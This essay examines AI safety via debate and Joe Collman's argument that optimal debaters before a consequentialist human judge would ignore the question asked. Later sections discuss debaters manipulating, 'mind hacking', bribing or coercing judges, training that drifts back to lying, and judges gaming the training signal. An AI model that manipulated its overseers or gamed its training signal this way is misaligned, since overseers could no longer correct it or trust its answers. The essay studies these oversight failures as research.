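# Optimal play in human-judged AI debate: why the winning strategy may not answer the question asked

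## How does AI debate work, and what is winning supposed to show?

AI safety via debate, usually called debate, is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions when people cannot easily check the answers. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue about it before a judge, who picks a winner, and training makes these debaters better at winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that honest argument would be the winning strategy, so that a person could supervise a system that knows far more than any person does.

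In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Joe Collman (2021) argues that the best way to win a debate before a human judge is usually to offer something more valuable than an answer to the question. He argues that this is true even if the judge only ever comes to believe true things, whereas most worries about debate are that a clever debater might talk the judge into something false. Whether he is right depends on easily missed details of the game, above all on what the judge is supposed to reward.

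### The game

A system can learn some tasks by imitating a person's demonstrations. For tasks a person cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an awkwardly built robot, the person can score the system's attempts. Answers with flaws too subtle for the person to find are harder to judge. A system could be trained to point out the flaws, but its criticisms may be wrong in ways the person cannot see, and criticisms of those criticisms may have the same problem. Debate turns this regress into a game. One debater makes a claim, the other attacks it, the first challenges that attack, and they continue until they reach something the judge can assess.

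The simplest version has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

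A question might be "Should we interview Eve?" with a résumé attached, and an answer can be any sentence of moderate length. Unlike in a courtroom or a school debating contest, each debater chooses what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The zero-sum reward is also deliberate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward. Two debaters with a common interest could settle on statements that sound consistent but are all lies.

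The debaters learn by self-play, as Go programs have done. The same network can play both sides, so each improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent. Human verdicts are expensive, so the plan allows a second model to learn to predict them and judge most of the debates in the human's place. Whether the human or the model judges, the choice of winner is the training signal that shapes how the debaters argue in later debates.

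After training, the debate itself is optional. The system can give its opening answer to a user's question and stop there. Training favors opening answers that are likely to win a debate, so the user receives that kind of answer, without any supporting argument or a judge to assess it.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues use the question "Where should I go on vacation?" to explain why the best answer should win. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The judge would find that answer hard to assess alone, because they can't tell whether a better one exists. The other debater, Bob, says Bali. If the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, two answers are enough to find the best one in the world. Alice has to open with it, because Bob could beat any other answer by naming somewhere better.

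Real judges overlook things, so the debaters continue past their opening answers to point out what the judge has missed. Suppose Alice recommends a trip to Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then reminds the judge that their passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt certain of Bali before Alice mentioned the passport and certain of Alaska afterward, so the judge's confidence is a poor signal for when to stop. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind.

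A debate over Alaska and Bali leaves out most of what could be said, such as Bali's beaches, the Alaskan summer, or that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. The complete case for an answer is a tree containing every point, every reply to it and every reply to the reply. The tree is far too large to show anyone, so a debate follows one path down it. The reason to trust that path is that the debaters are strong. If Alice had a better line of attack than the passport, she would have used it, so a loss on the passport is evidence that the other lines lose as well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) sketches another line, in which Alaska's advocate says that Bali is too hot, hears that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, replies that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and is told that it is January. Similarly, a Go novice who cannot evaluate a single move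 can still count the score at the end and learn which of two strong players was probably better. Irving and colleagues support this intuition with a theorem about an idealised judge.

Wei Dai noticed something odd about the example in the LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). It is unclear why Alice would bring up the passport when she knows that Bob has a strong reply. And if honesty is the better strategy, both debaters will most likely open with the same answer and have nothing to dispute. Irving replied that the rest of the game doesn't matter once both have given the same true answer. He was more concerned with how debaters play near that point, and whether agreement could become attractive in itself, so that both say the same slightly wrong thing. The Alaska and Bali exchange is therefore best read as an illustration of the pressure towards good opening answers, since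 transcripts from fully trained debaters would probably contain less dispute.

### The central claim

All of this depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state as their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a photograph that both debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that it shows a dog, cannot admit that there is a green eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass. But grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to tell another lie to support the first. He has to make each lie fit the surrounding facts, which Alice's true statements already do. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal.

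People at OpenAI played this game informally, and the honest side usually won. That is weak evidence for harder subjects, and the proposal treats whether the honest side wins as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The outcome also depends heavily on the judge. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no premise to argue from that the judge accepts. Irving and Askell's intuition is that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and biases, so a good judge would reach conclusions far beyond their unaided ability and a badly biased one would get worse.

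If the central claim holds, we can hope for three things. The first is that, at equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details the other missed. The second is that ordinary training methods can approximately find such an equilibrium and stay near it. The third is that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to use debate.

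### Optimal play and equilibrium

The terms "strategy" and "optimal play" come from game theory. A strategy is a complete plan for how to answer each question and how to respond to every possible statement by the opponent. Let w(a, b) be the probability that Alice wins when she follows strategy a and Bob follows strategy b. Bob's probability of winning is then 1 − w(a, b). Optimal play for Alice is the strategy that does best against the strongest possible opponent, which is the a that maximizes the lowest value of w(a, b) over all of Bob's strategies.

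An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, a\* and b\*, such that neither debater gains by changing its own. In symbols, for every alternative a and b:

w(a, b\*) ≤ w(a\*, b\*) ≤ w(a\*, b)

On the left, Alice cannot raise her chance of winning by switching from a\* while Bob plays b\*, and on the right, Bob cannot lower it by switching from b\* while Alice plays a\*. Irving and colleagues mostly refer to equilibria because debaters move simultaneously in some versions of the game, and because a debater with limited capacity may be unable to work out all the consequences of the moves it sees.

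All of these formulas depend on the judge, even though the judge doesn't appear in them, because w records how a particular judge decides. Replacing the judge, or changing how the same judge picks winners, may change the optimal strategy even if the debaters stay the same. "Optimal" here means optimal for winning, so whether the optimal strategy is also honest or responsive to the question has to be shown separately.

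No real system will play optimally, but reasoning about optimal play is useful because it indicates where training is heading. If honesty wins against every opponent, then more training and more capable models should make debaters more honest. If some other strategy wins, the same improvements make that strategy more common, and a method that seemed to work with weak debaters will get worse as they get stronger. This reasoning doesn't show how close any given system is to optimal play.

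Irving and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that approximately optimal play is what matters in practice. They hope that near-optimal debaters will sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument". Training could also cycle. Once the debaters become honest, they could forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI also warned that debate is not guaranteed to arrive at optimal play or correct statements. Collman distinguishes the best strategy for a debater with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power from the best one available to a model of a given size that knows a given amount. He says his own argument is clearer for the unlimited debater.

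### What the judge decides

The judge picks a winner by following instructions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues give a sample: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." This doesn't mention the question being debated. Neither does their summary of the method, in which the judge decides who "gave the most true, useful information", and Irving and Askell describe the judge's task in nearly the same words. A sensible judge would probably take "useful" to mean useful for answering the question, but the judge has to supply that restriction.

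Other descriptions of the game tie the verdict more closely to the answers. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), the human approves one of the two answers, which rewards the system that gave it. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, covers work at OpenAI in late 2019. Under its experimental rules, the judge decides whether a claim together with an objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. These rules specify what the judge is assessing, although "helpful" is still somewhat open to interpretation.

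The 2018 proposal also deliberately has judges decide some debates on grounds other than who gave the better answer. A judge may punish a debater whose opponent has exposed a misleading statement, even if the result leaves the original question unanswered. A judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, for instance by showing that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to rank with any confidence. In the vacation debate, if Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no…Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. He should win even if Hawaii is the best of the three destinations and the judge now thinks so, since a debater who can switch answers midway has less reason to open with the best one. In these cases the judge uses the verdict as an incentive to shape how debaters behave.

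Three things can differ in any debate: the best direct answer to the question the debaters received, what the judge believes afterward (including which answer is best), and the verdict, which is the judge's choice of winner. Training uses only the verdict.

Suppose the vacation debate goes differently. Alice says Bali, which is the best choice. Bob ignores the question and proves that the manufacturer has recalled the judge's car because the brakes fail. Both debaters have told the truth, and the judge believes them both. Under the sample instruction, read literally, Bob wins because his true statement is more useful, even though he never named a destination and the judge knows that Bali is the best answer.

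If lies are harder to sustain than to refute, as the central claim holds, the judge's belief should tend to match the truth. For the verdict to match it too, we must also assume that the judge, having seen which answer is better, will pick the debater who gave it. In the discussion under *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy wanted the judge to state an honest opinion, which would make the verdict a report of belief by definition. A human judge can still break such a rule. In a comment on his own post, Collman distinguishes believing that X is the better answer from deciding that X should win, given the likely consequences. He writes that he started by asking what instructions to give the judge, and came to think that the real question was how the judge will act. His answer was "however the debaters are able to persuade the judge to act".

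## Why would the best strategy ignore the question?

The reasoning that makes Alice open with the best vacation destination applies to any ranking the judge uses. If the judge ranks outputs by how much good it would do to select them, Alice has to open with the output that would do the most good, and that probably won't be a destination.

Collman calls his version of this the question-ignoring argument. LessWrong's index of posts on debate, *Debate (AI safety technique)*, dates it to 27 January 2021. He applies it to any debate with a human judge in which the debaters may word their answers as they like. He also thinks debate is just the clearest case of a wider problem. People approve of a system that does the task they set, but they also approve of many other things, so training a system to win approval doesn't guarantee that it will do the task.

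### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A consequentialist judge, who picks the winner by the expected results of the choice, is always implicitly asking which decision would be best for the world by their own values.
2. Once enough is at stake, the judge acts on that implicit question and sets aside the instruction to pick the best answer.
3. Under optimal play a great deal is always at stake, because the debaters always have extremely valuable information to offer.
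4. The most valuable information usually has nothing to do with the question asked.

If all four hold, the winning output is usually an off-question answer, one that offers other information in place of a direct answer.

The first premise mostly defines the judge as someone who cares how things turn out, and it doesn't require any particular moral theory. The second is a claim about how such a person behaves. Many people would break a minor rule for a large enough benefit, and the judge doesn't have to think of the reason for breaking it, since a debater who would gain from the exception can supply one.

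The third premise depends on the word "optimal". An optimal debater has no limits, so it would know things worth far more to the judge than the answer to an ordinary question. Collman argues that a great deal would be lost if the judge followed the rules now and waited until next week to get this information by asking a better question. By his very rough estimate, which he invites readers to correct, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars per second permanently out of reach, and with them at least 10^20 lives that might have been lived. He thinks the expected loss from existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) is much larger. Each second of delay in reducing that risk means losing a thousand stars on a wildly optimistic estimate, and ten million by his own guess.

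A judge who gives little weight to people who might one day exist won't be persuaded by this. But the premise doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, because a treatment for a common disease also does less good the later it arrives, and an optimal debater would know about treatments too.

The fourth premise rests on how people choose questions. Someone asks where to go on vacation because they want a vacation, not because they have searched everything the debaters know and found that vacations are the most important topic. It would therefore be a coincidence if the most valuable output were about vacations. Let V(x) be the value the judge places on selecting output x. An optimal debater looks for the x that maximizes V(x) within the length limit, so the question affects the result only if it changes V. If it barely changes V, the debater should open with nearly the same output whether the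 question is about vacations or arithmetic. The debater wouldn't repeat that output forever, because information loses most of its value once people have it, unless it is urgent advice that nobody has followed yet.

The exception is when a person happens to ask about the most important thing, because the direct answer to their question is then also the most valuable output.

### What is 2 + 2?

Collman imagines a debate on the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob instead describes something people could do immediately to reduce existential risk, resolve many coordination problems and move toward aligned AI. He also argues convincingly that selecting his output, with the training signal this sends, would be best for the world by the judge's own values. The judge has been told to select the response that best answers the question and to give a level of certainty.

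Alice has followed the instructions. The judge can be sure that 4 is correct and that Bob hasn't answered. Collman expects the judge to pick Bob anyway, because the choice is between doing an enormous amount of good and following a rule.

He has to leave the content of Bob's proposal blank because nobody knows what an optimal debater would say. This makes the example easy to doubt, but he replies that his argument doesn't require this particular proposal. If a debater can make a convincing case for any output that matters more than the direct answer, the direct answer loses. So to rely on debate to answer questions, we would have to be confident that for most questions, no such case exists. That is much harder to show than that Bob's pitch, as sketched, is unpersuasive.

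Alice isn't playing optimally here. At equilibrium, both debaters would open with the most valuable output they could find, and neither would mention 4. Neither debater needs a goal beyond winning the current debate. In Collman's example, only the judge has to care about what happens afterward. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game, and argue that because the game is zero-sum, debaters who can learn from past debates still have no reason to play differently.

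### Why not say "4" and add the rest?

Bob could have both answered the question and given the judge the valuable information by saying "4, and by the way…" before his proposal. Collman raises this objection himself and responds that outputs have a length limit. If an answer can contain at most k bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, the judge's implicit question becomes "Which k bit output's selection would maximally improve the world?" Including "4" would leave Bob less room for his proposal.

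In their 2019 experiments, for example, Barnes and colleagues limited a debater's argument to 250 characters per round. English carries roughly one bit per character. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) cites Claude Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter and a later gambling-based estimate of 1.25 to 1.35. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a figure from language models that works out at 3.7 bits per token (the word fragment these models process), or about 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. With a 250-character limit, k is therefore about 250, with a range of about 150 to 340 on the older estimates.

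The direct answer, "4" followed by a full stop and a space, takes three characters, or about three bits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the judge values a correct sum at 1 unit and the best 250 characters of other information at 1,000,000 units, spread evenly over the text. Opening with "4" then gains 1 unit but displaces 3/250 of the other information, worth 12,000 units, so an optimal debater leaves it out.

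The other information can be much less valuable than that and still displace the direct answer. If the answer takes d characters, the best strategy leaves it out once a full 250 characters of other information are worth more than 250/d times as much as the answer.

| Length of the direct answer | Share of the limit | The answer drops out if the other information is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
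| 3 characters | 1.2% | 83 times the answer |
| 50 characters | 20% | 5 times the answer |
| 125 characters | 50% | 2 times the answer |
| 250 characters | 100% | the answer itself |

"4" is one of the hardest answers to displace because it is so short that it leaves room for other statements. A useful answer to a difficult question may take up the whole length limit, so a debater with anything more valuable to say would leave the answer out.

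The assumption that value is spread evenly makes the case look stronger than it is. The least useful three characters of a message are usually worth much less than the average three, and Bob could probably make room for "4" by choosing a shorter word. Ordinary prose has plenty of slack, since 26 letters and a space could carry up to log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per character, while English carries one. A strictly optimal debater would already have compressed its message as far as the judge could tolerate, but a debater who is only excellent loses very little by starting with "4", and gains something if the judge cares at all about the instructions. Including the direct answer helps whenever A + R is greater than the value of what it displaces, where A is the value of the answer itself and R is the value the judge places on respecting the rules.

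The length limit also matters. Irving and colleagues discuss answers as long as a 100-page report, which the debaters would show to the judge in parts. With that much room, the last three characters add almost nothing, so a debater has little reason to leave out "4".

When answers must be very short, debaters who fall short of optimal play will probably give a brief direct answer followed by something else. Collman guesses that optimal debaters would use zero bits on direct answers to most questions, but he is much less sure about debaters who are highly capable but not optimal. He expects a gradual change in which debaters first clarify and adjust the question, then generalise and extend it, then append other material, and finally ignore the question. The length limit allows this because a debater can shift space from the direct answer to other information a little at a time.

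The question can still shape the output by letting the debater convey some information in fewer characters. Suppose other information is worth 10 units per character, and a debater knows about a damaged bridge, worth 300 units to report. If someone has asked which of two bridges to repair first, the debater can write "North: cracked cable", which takes 20 characters and displaces only 200 units of other information, so they include it. If the question is about something else, the debater has to explain which bridge they mean. That might take 60 characters and displace 600 units, so they leave it out. With these numbers, the question matters only for information worth between 200 and 600 units, because anything more valuable is included regardless of the question and anything less valuable is left out. Collman's own example is that the question lets Bob write "4" instead of "2 + 2 = 4", which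 he admits isn't tremendously useful.

### The same choice at every statement

A debater still faces this trade-off after the opening answer. Each later statement can support what they have already said, offer new information the judge will value, or do some of both. Collman expects the problem to recur at every step unless someone throws out the transcript and makes the judge forget it.

Suppose Bob has made a claim that would be worth 1,000 units if true, and the judge is 60% confident in it. If he uses his next statement to give evidence, he can raise the judge's confidence to 70%, which adds 100 units of expected value. If he instead makes a new claim worth 500 units that the judge would find 30% likely, he adds 150, so he makes the new claim. As the debate continues, the transcript fills with valuable claims, and Bob defends each only until another claim becomes a better use of the space.

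Whether this is bad depends on how confident people must be before a claim is useful to them. If they can test an idea with a cheap and safe experiment, it may be enough for someone to mention it. Other claims are useless until people are nearly certain of them. For those, evidence that raises the judge's confidence from 90% to 99% could be more useful than any new information, and Bob has good reason to supply it. The worrying case is an experiment that looks safe but isn't. Checking its safety takes up space in the debate, and neither debater will do it if both can gain more by saying something else. Collman thinks the overall effect is probably undesirable, though he isn't sure.

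This could undermine the mechanism that is supposed to keep debaters honest. Alice's point about the passport was useful because it exposed a possible flaw in Bob's answer. If she could win more easily with unrelated good news, she might never mention the passport. Lying could still be harder than refuting a lie, but that doesn't help if refuting lies is no longer the best way to win. A judge who rewards true but irrelevant information may therefore have less protection against false information. Irving and colleagues partly recognise this, writing that near-optimal debaters' behaviour depends critically on the judge and the instructions, especially on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with hearing about flaws.

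### What Collman does not claim, and how sure he is

Collman doesn't claim that training would end in misalignment. If debate always produced the information that would most improve the world, he would call that a good problem to have. He also doesn't claim that the debaters deceive or manipulate the judge. For example, telling someone that their house is on fire isn't malign, even if they asked what 2 + 2 is.

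He is mainly concerned about training. Developers can guide a question-answering system by choosing its questions, either to give it practice where it is weak or to keep to a narrow class on which they expect honest answers to win. Neither method works once the output stops depending on the question, and as he puts it, they would have to adjust the world instead. A dishonest debater can also choose from many more things to say, including grand proposals that appeal to a judge's biases. This becomes harder to notice because a well-behaved debater would sometimes ignore the question too.

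Collman is more than 99% confident that this is an issue for optimal play before human consequentialist judges. He is much less sure what it means in practice, and puts 70% on the combined claim that he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and that people can't safely ignore the problem. Both figures are personal estimates, not experimental results. The first applies only to consequentialist judges and doesn't indicate how many real judges would behave that way. He expected some readers to find the main point almost trivially obvious, which makes sense because little is left to prove once the premises are granted.

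### Which premise matters most?

The fourth premise, that the question asked isn't the one that most needs asking, is hard to deny for everyday questions. It fails when somebody has already worked out what most needs asking, but few questions are chosen that way. The third premise, that the debaters have something more valuable to offer than a good answer, is safe to assume under optimal play, where they know everything. It is much less safe for real systems, which may have nothing better to offer. How capable debaters would have to be for the premise to hold is a separate problem. If either premise fails, the argument covers fewer cases but still holds in the rest.

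The argument fails without the second premise. If the judge considers only which response answers the question, Bob's million units of value don't count, and Alice wins with "4". The argument therefore depends most on how the judge decides, and Collman acknowledges that the practical effects vary a great deal with the judge and the format of the debate.

The instructions also affect how much the argument relies on the second premise. Under the sample instruction from Irving and colleagues, even an obedient judge could pick Bob, as with the recalled car. The instructions in Collman's example tie the verdict to the question, so the outcome there depends on whether the judge will follow them when a debater offers a good reason not to.

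It is also unclear how much the judge gains by breaking the rule, since they have read both outputs by the time they vote and can act on Bob's information even if they declare Alice the winner. Even if that information is worth a million units, the verdict may be worth much less. The verdict would matter that much only if it changed something the judge cares about, which in Collman's account is mainly what the debaters will say in future debates.

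## Why would a judge reward a non-answer that can be read anyway?

One commenter on *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* objected that the judge can use both outputs, whichever one wins. As the judge, the commenter would probably call "4" the correct answer but still be very interested in Bob's output. Collman agreed that the judge can use both.

He expects Bob to win anyway because of the training signal. The judge already has Bob's information, so its value doesn't favor either verdict. But the verdict can change later debates. If Bob wins, training makes off-question answers more likely, and a judge who thinks those answers are worth more than direct ones has a reason to encourage them.

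### The burning building

Collman compares the judge's situation to being in a building that is on fire, about to fall off a cliff and at risk from a stampede of enraged elephants. The judge, the debaters and the question writers are all inside, and the question writers don't know about most of these dangers or are ignoring them. Someone asks, "What time should we have lunch?" One debater says one o'clock would be best. The other says there is a fire, and persuades the judge that this is true and that there are many other major threats.

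The judge has reason to reward the first debater for mentioning the fire, because the strategy that led to that warning is also the one most likely to reveal the other dangers. The judge could still escape after awarding the win to "one o'clock", but that award would train debaters to talk about lunch. Collman adds that the judge may just pick the sane answer without reasoning this far. He thinks very few judges, if any, would favor "one o'clock" while the building burned, and that we wouldn't want their values to have much influence.

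The example depends on there being other dangers that nobody has mentioned yet. If the fire were the only threat, then once the judge had heard about it, later debates would have nothing as important to reveal, and the judge would lose little by rewarding the answer about lunch. So Collman's reply works only if the debater always has more valuable information that nobody has asked for, which an optimal debater would have but a real one might not.

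### When is the training signal worth it?

Collman doesn't put the trade-off into a formula. The following model is not his, and its numbers are invented, but it makes clear what his reply needs. The off-question answer wins when

n × d × (u − v) > c

Here n is the number of future debates that the verdict can influence, and d is how much the verdict raises the chance that each of them produces a useful off-question answer instead of a direct one. To the judge, u is the value of that off-question answer and v is the value of the direct answer it replaces. The judge's loss, c, is the loss of some control over the system through the choice of questions, plus whatever the judge thinks is lost by breaking the instructions. The formula leaves out the information in the current debate because the judge keeps it whatever the verdict.

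Suppose 10,000 debates remain, and a win for Bob raises the chance of an off-question answer in each by 1 in 10,000. On average, his win then replaces one direct answer with an off-question answer. If a direct answer is worth 1 unit and an off-question answer 1,000, the gain is 999 units. This exceeds the loss of control, which we set at 100 units, so Bob wins. If an off-question answer is worth only 20 units, the gain is 19 units and Alice wins with "4".

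One human verdict among thousands can still affect many others if a second model learns from human verdicts and judges most of the debates. Even when a verdict has little effect, its harm may shrink along with its benefit. If each changed debate adds its own harm k, then c is n × d × k, so n and d cancel out and the judge only has to compare u − v with k. In that case, a verdict's small effect is no reason to follow the rules.

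The hardest quantity to estimate is u, the average value of the off-question answers that Bob's win would encourage, not the value of the information he has just given. Those answers may include attractive proposals that don't work. The judge has to estimate their average value from an example that Bob chose to help him win.

### Do people decide with training in mind?

There is some experimental evidence that people choose differently when they think their choices will train an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. Each experiment had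 roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the payouts ranged from $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU.

This supports the part of Collman's reply that might seem most artificial. Ordinary people do accept a worse immediate result to shape what a system learns. But the participants weren't breaking any rule by rejecting an unfair offer, whereas a debate judge has instructions about how to decide. The studies don't show how many judges would disobey those instructions to influence training.

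Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same motive mathematically in systems that learn from people's comparisons of outputs. They assume that each person may misreport their preferences to push the trained system towards what they want. The existing methods they examine are vulnerable to this. In their worst case, one person who disagrees with everybody else exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, and gains enough influence to make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

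Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k people and no further assumptions, any method that always makes honesty each person's best policy can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. This limit disappears with one person, since there are no competing preferences. A lone debate judge still has a motive to misreport, because the judge is told to choose the output that best answers the question but wants something else from the system.

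### Is this Newcomb's problem?

Another commenter wondered whether Collman's judge has to think about being the kind of judge to whom debaters give useful information. They compared this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to choose as though your choice could affect a prediction already made.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes. The left box holds a thousand dollars, and the right box holds either a million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the right one. A demon has already predicted your choice, and put the million in the right box only if it expected you to take that box alone. If you can see the million, taking both boxes gets you more money, but people who would do that rarely see the million. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz recalls students who argued for taking one box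 because committing to do so makes the million more likely to be there.

The commenter likened picking the useful non-answer to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and picking "4" while still using Bob's information to taking both. If debaters expect a judge to pick "4" anyway, they have no reason to offer the information, just as the million is missing when the predictor expects someone to take both boxes. The commenter therefore suggested that developers could get direct answers by choosing a judge who doesn't reason like a one-boxer.

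Collman replied that the judge needs no exotic decision theory to see a reason to pick Bob, because a verdict changes later debates through training. A judge who has never heard of Newcomb's problem, and who considers only the effects of their own choice, can see that reason, especially if Bob points it out. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the demon has already filled the boxes, so the choice can't change what is in them. The comparison fits better after training, when the debaters can still predict the judge but the verdict no longer changes the debaters.

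### Repeated debates and a fixed judge

Irving and colleagues claim that repetition doesn't change optimal play. Whatever Alice gains over a series of debates, Bob loses, so he has no reason to help her with a long-term plan. The judge's interest in later debates may seem to conflict with this claim.

Their argument is about the debaters. The judge isn't a player in the zero-sum game, and can gain from better information without making either debater lose more often. They also take the judge's way of deciding as given. In their experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a classifier they had trained in advance, and they explicitly treated it as fixed when they worked out the debaters' optimal play.

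Both claims can therefore be true. If a judge consistently rewards whatever output has the best effect on training, repeating the debate still gives the debaters no reason to sacrifice one debate for another. Even in a single debate, each debater should open with the output this judge rewards, which may not answer the question.

### Could the judge wait and ask later?

A patient judge could follow the rules and ask for the valuable information later. This objection is stronger than it may look, because it reduces u to the value of getting information sooner. In the model above, if a week's delay loses only 1% of an off-question answer's 1,000 units, getting that answer early is worth 10 units. The gain is then 9 units, and "4" wins. People wouldn't have to know what to ask, since they could regularly hold a debate on "What do we most need to hear?"

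Collman answers that delay in reducing existential risk does harm, and thinks a capable debater could persuade the judge of this because the harm is real. He also considers a more cautious objection, that following the protocol is itself the best way to reduce risk because it leads to a safer and more flexible system. Even then, a direct answer to a trivial question, such as "4", would have to beat a suggestion for making the debate protocol safer or for approaching existential risk more carefully, and a judge who cares about safety might well prefer either suggestion.

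Waiting therefore works well if an off-question answer will be just as useful later, but poorly if the answer is urgent, such as a warning about a fire. Which kind debaters would usually offer depends on what they know.

### Would a sensible judge protect the training?

One argument is that if rewarding non-answers seriously damages training, a judge who cares about consequences should take that into account and follow the rules, and if the damage is minor, there isn't much of a problem. Collman finds this plausible but doesn't think it clearly succeeds. The debater could argue that the system only needs practice at answering important questions, and that this question isn't important. The debater could also argue that the system can still improve when the rules are broken, even though people can no longer guide it with their questions, and that a stream of the most useful information might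 be better for the world than a system that answers those questions. Collman expects the argument about training to work only when the non-answer isn't much more valuable than the direct answer.

Collman thinks it is a better argument for judging at random, so that the direct answer wins with some probability p and the non-answer wins otherwise. But optimal debaters would then always choose the option more likely to win, rather than mixing the two. Suppose p is 60%. A debater who answers the question wins 60% of the time against an opponent who ignores it and 50% against one who answers. Ignoring the question lowers those chances to 50% and 40%, so both debaters would always answer. If p were 40%, ignoring the question would be better against either opponent, and neither debater would answer. Collman allows p to depend on the context, which would produce direct answers where p is above one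 half and off-question answers where it is below.

The commenter who pointed out that the judge can use both outputs also asked why a rational judge would encourage a habit that Collman himself calls probably undesirable. A judge who knows the habit is bad could just refuse to reward it. Collman replied that the judge can believe the habit is bad in general and still think, perhaps wrongly, that the present case is an exception. Debaters also look for whichever exception the judge will find most convincing, so a judge who makes only rare exceptions will keep meeting cases that seem to deserve one.

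### Can the judge promise to follow the rules?

Developers can at least write instructions that rule out such exceptions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training with feedback from AI judges, one of the prompts bases the verdict solely on whether Alice's original solution is correct and tells the judge to ignore persuasive language. Under those rules, Alice would lose if her output didn't answer the question.

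A human who receives the same instructions still has to decide whether to follow them. Collman notes that humans can't make binding commitments in advance, and that merely saying they commit doesn't count. Having an overseer check the verdicts should help in practice if two people are harder to persuade than one, but a debater could still win by persuading both to accept an exception.

A judge doesn't always need to be able to commit to a rule in advance. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge who must choose between reports from an expert and a quack. In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert reports the truth, and the judge does as well as they could with commitment. But the model is a single game, so the judge has no later debates to influence. Collman's judge is tempted by effects outside the current debate, so a binding promise could matter to them even if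 it wouldn't help the judge in that model.

### What happens after training?

Once the verdict no longer affects training, d is zero and the judge gains nothing by rewarding the non-answer. The commenter who brought up Newcomb's problem had at first assumed that the debaters were already fully trained, so the judge's motive seemed puzzling. They then suggested that debaters who had learned to ignore questions during training would probably keep doing so afterward, even though it was no longer the best strategy.

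Collman expects the opposite if the debaters know that training has stopped and their only convincing arguments for ignoring the question were about the training signal. The end of training is a big change, but a system with superhuman ability to answer general questions should be able to work out which tactics now win. He doesn't consider this central because he is mainly concerned with behavior during training.

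The ultimatum game studies complicate his prediction. WashU reports that participants kept holding out for fair splits after learning that their decisions no longer trained an AI. If debate judges behave similarly, they may keep rewarding answers that don't address the question out of habit, and debaters who can predict this would keep giving them. A debater could also try to convince the judge that training was still happening.

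The judge would have another reason to reward a non-answer if the debater could withhold the information until it had won. Collman considers a debater who offers to reveal something valuable in one branch of a debate in return for a win in another. The bargain would be strange because the opponent usually knows the same things and could reveal them without asking for a win. The judge would also have to give rewards before the debate was over, and a judge who can cancel an early reward with a larger later one hasn't really committed to anything. Collman concludes that such bribes wouldn't work in the versions of debate he has seen.

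### Is it just manipulation under another name?

The commenter's objections lead to a dilemma. If the judge is right to pick the non-answer, the outcome is good and there is no problem. If the judge is wrong, the debater must have misled or manipulated them, which was already a known risk of debate. Irving and colleagues had discussed whether a strong enough system could "mind hack" a judge through text, and proposed defending against this with short statements and an opponent who exposes the attempt. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* also raises the possibility that debaters will bribe or coerce the judge, or find the equivalent of a software bug in the judge.

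Another commenter thought optimal play would consist mostly of manipulation. Researchers can find inputs that make neural networks behave bizarrely, and a debater optimizing its words against a human brain might find something similar, such as near-nonsense that produces a brief trance. The commenter would have been surprised by anything as coherent as a plan for a perpetual motion machine with a division by zero hidden in the physics, and even more surprised by a plan that worked. They expected useful output mainly when the length limit was too tight for an attack, and then only small hints that a person could quickly check.

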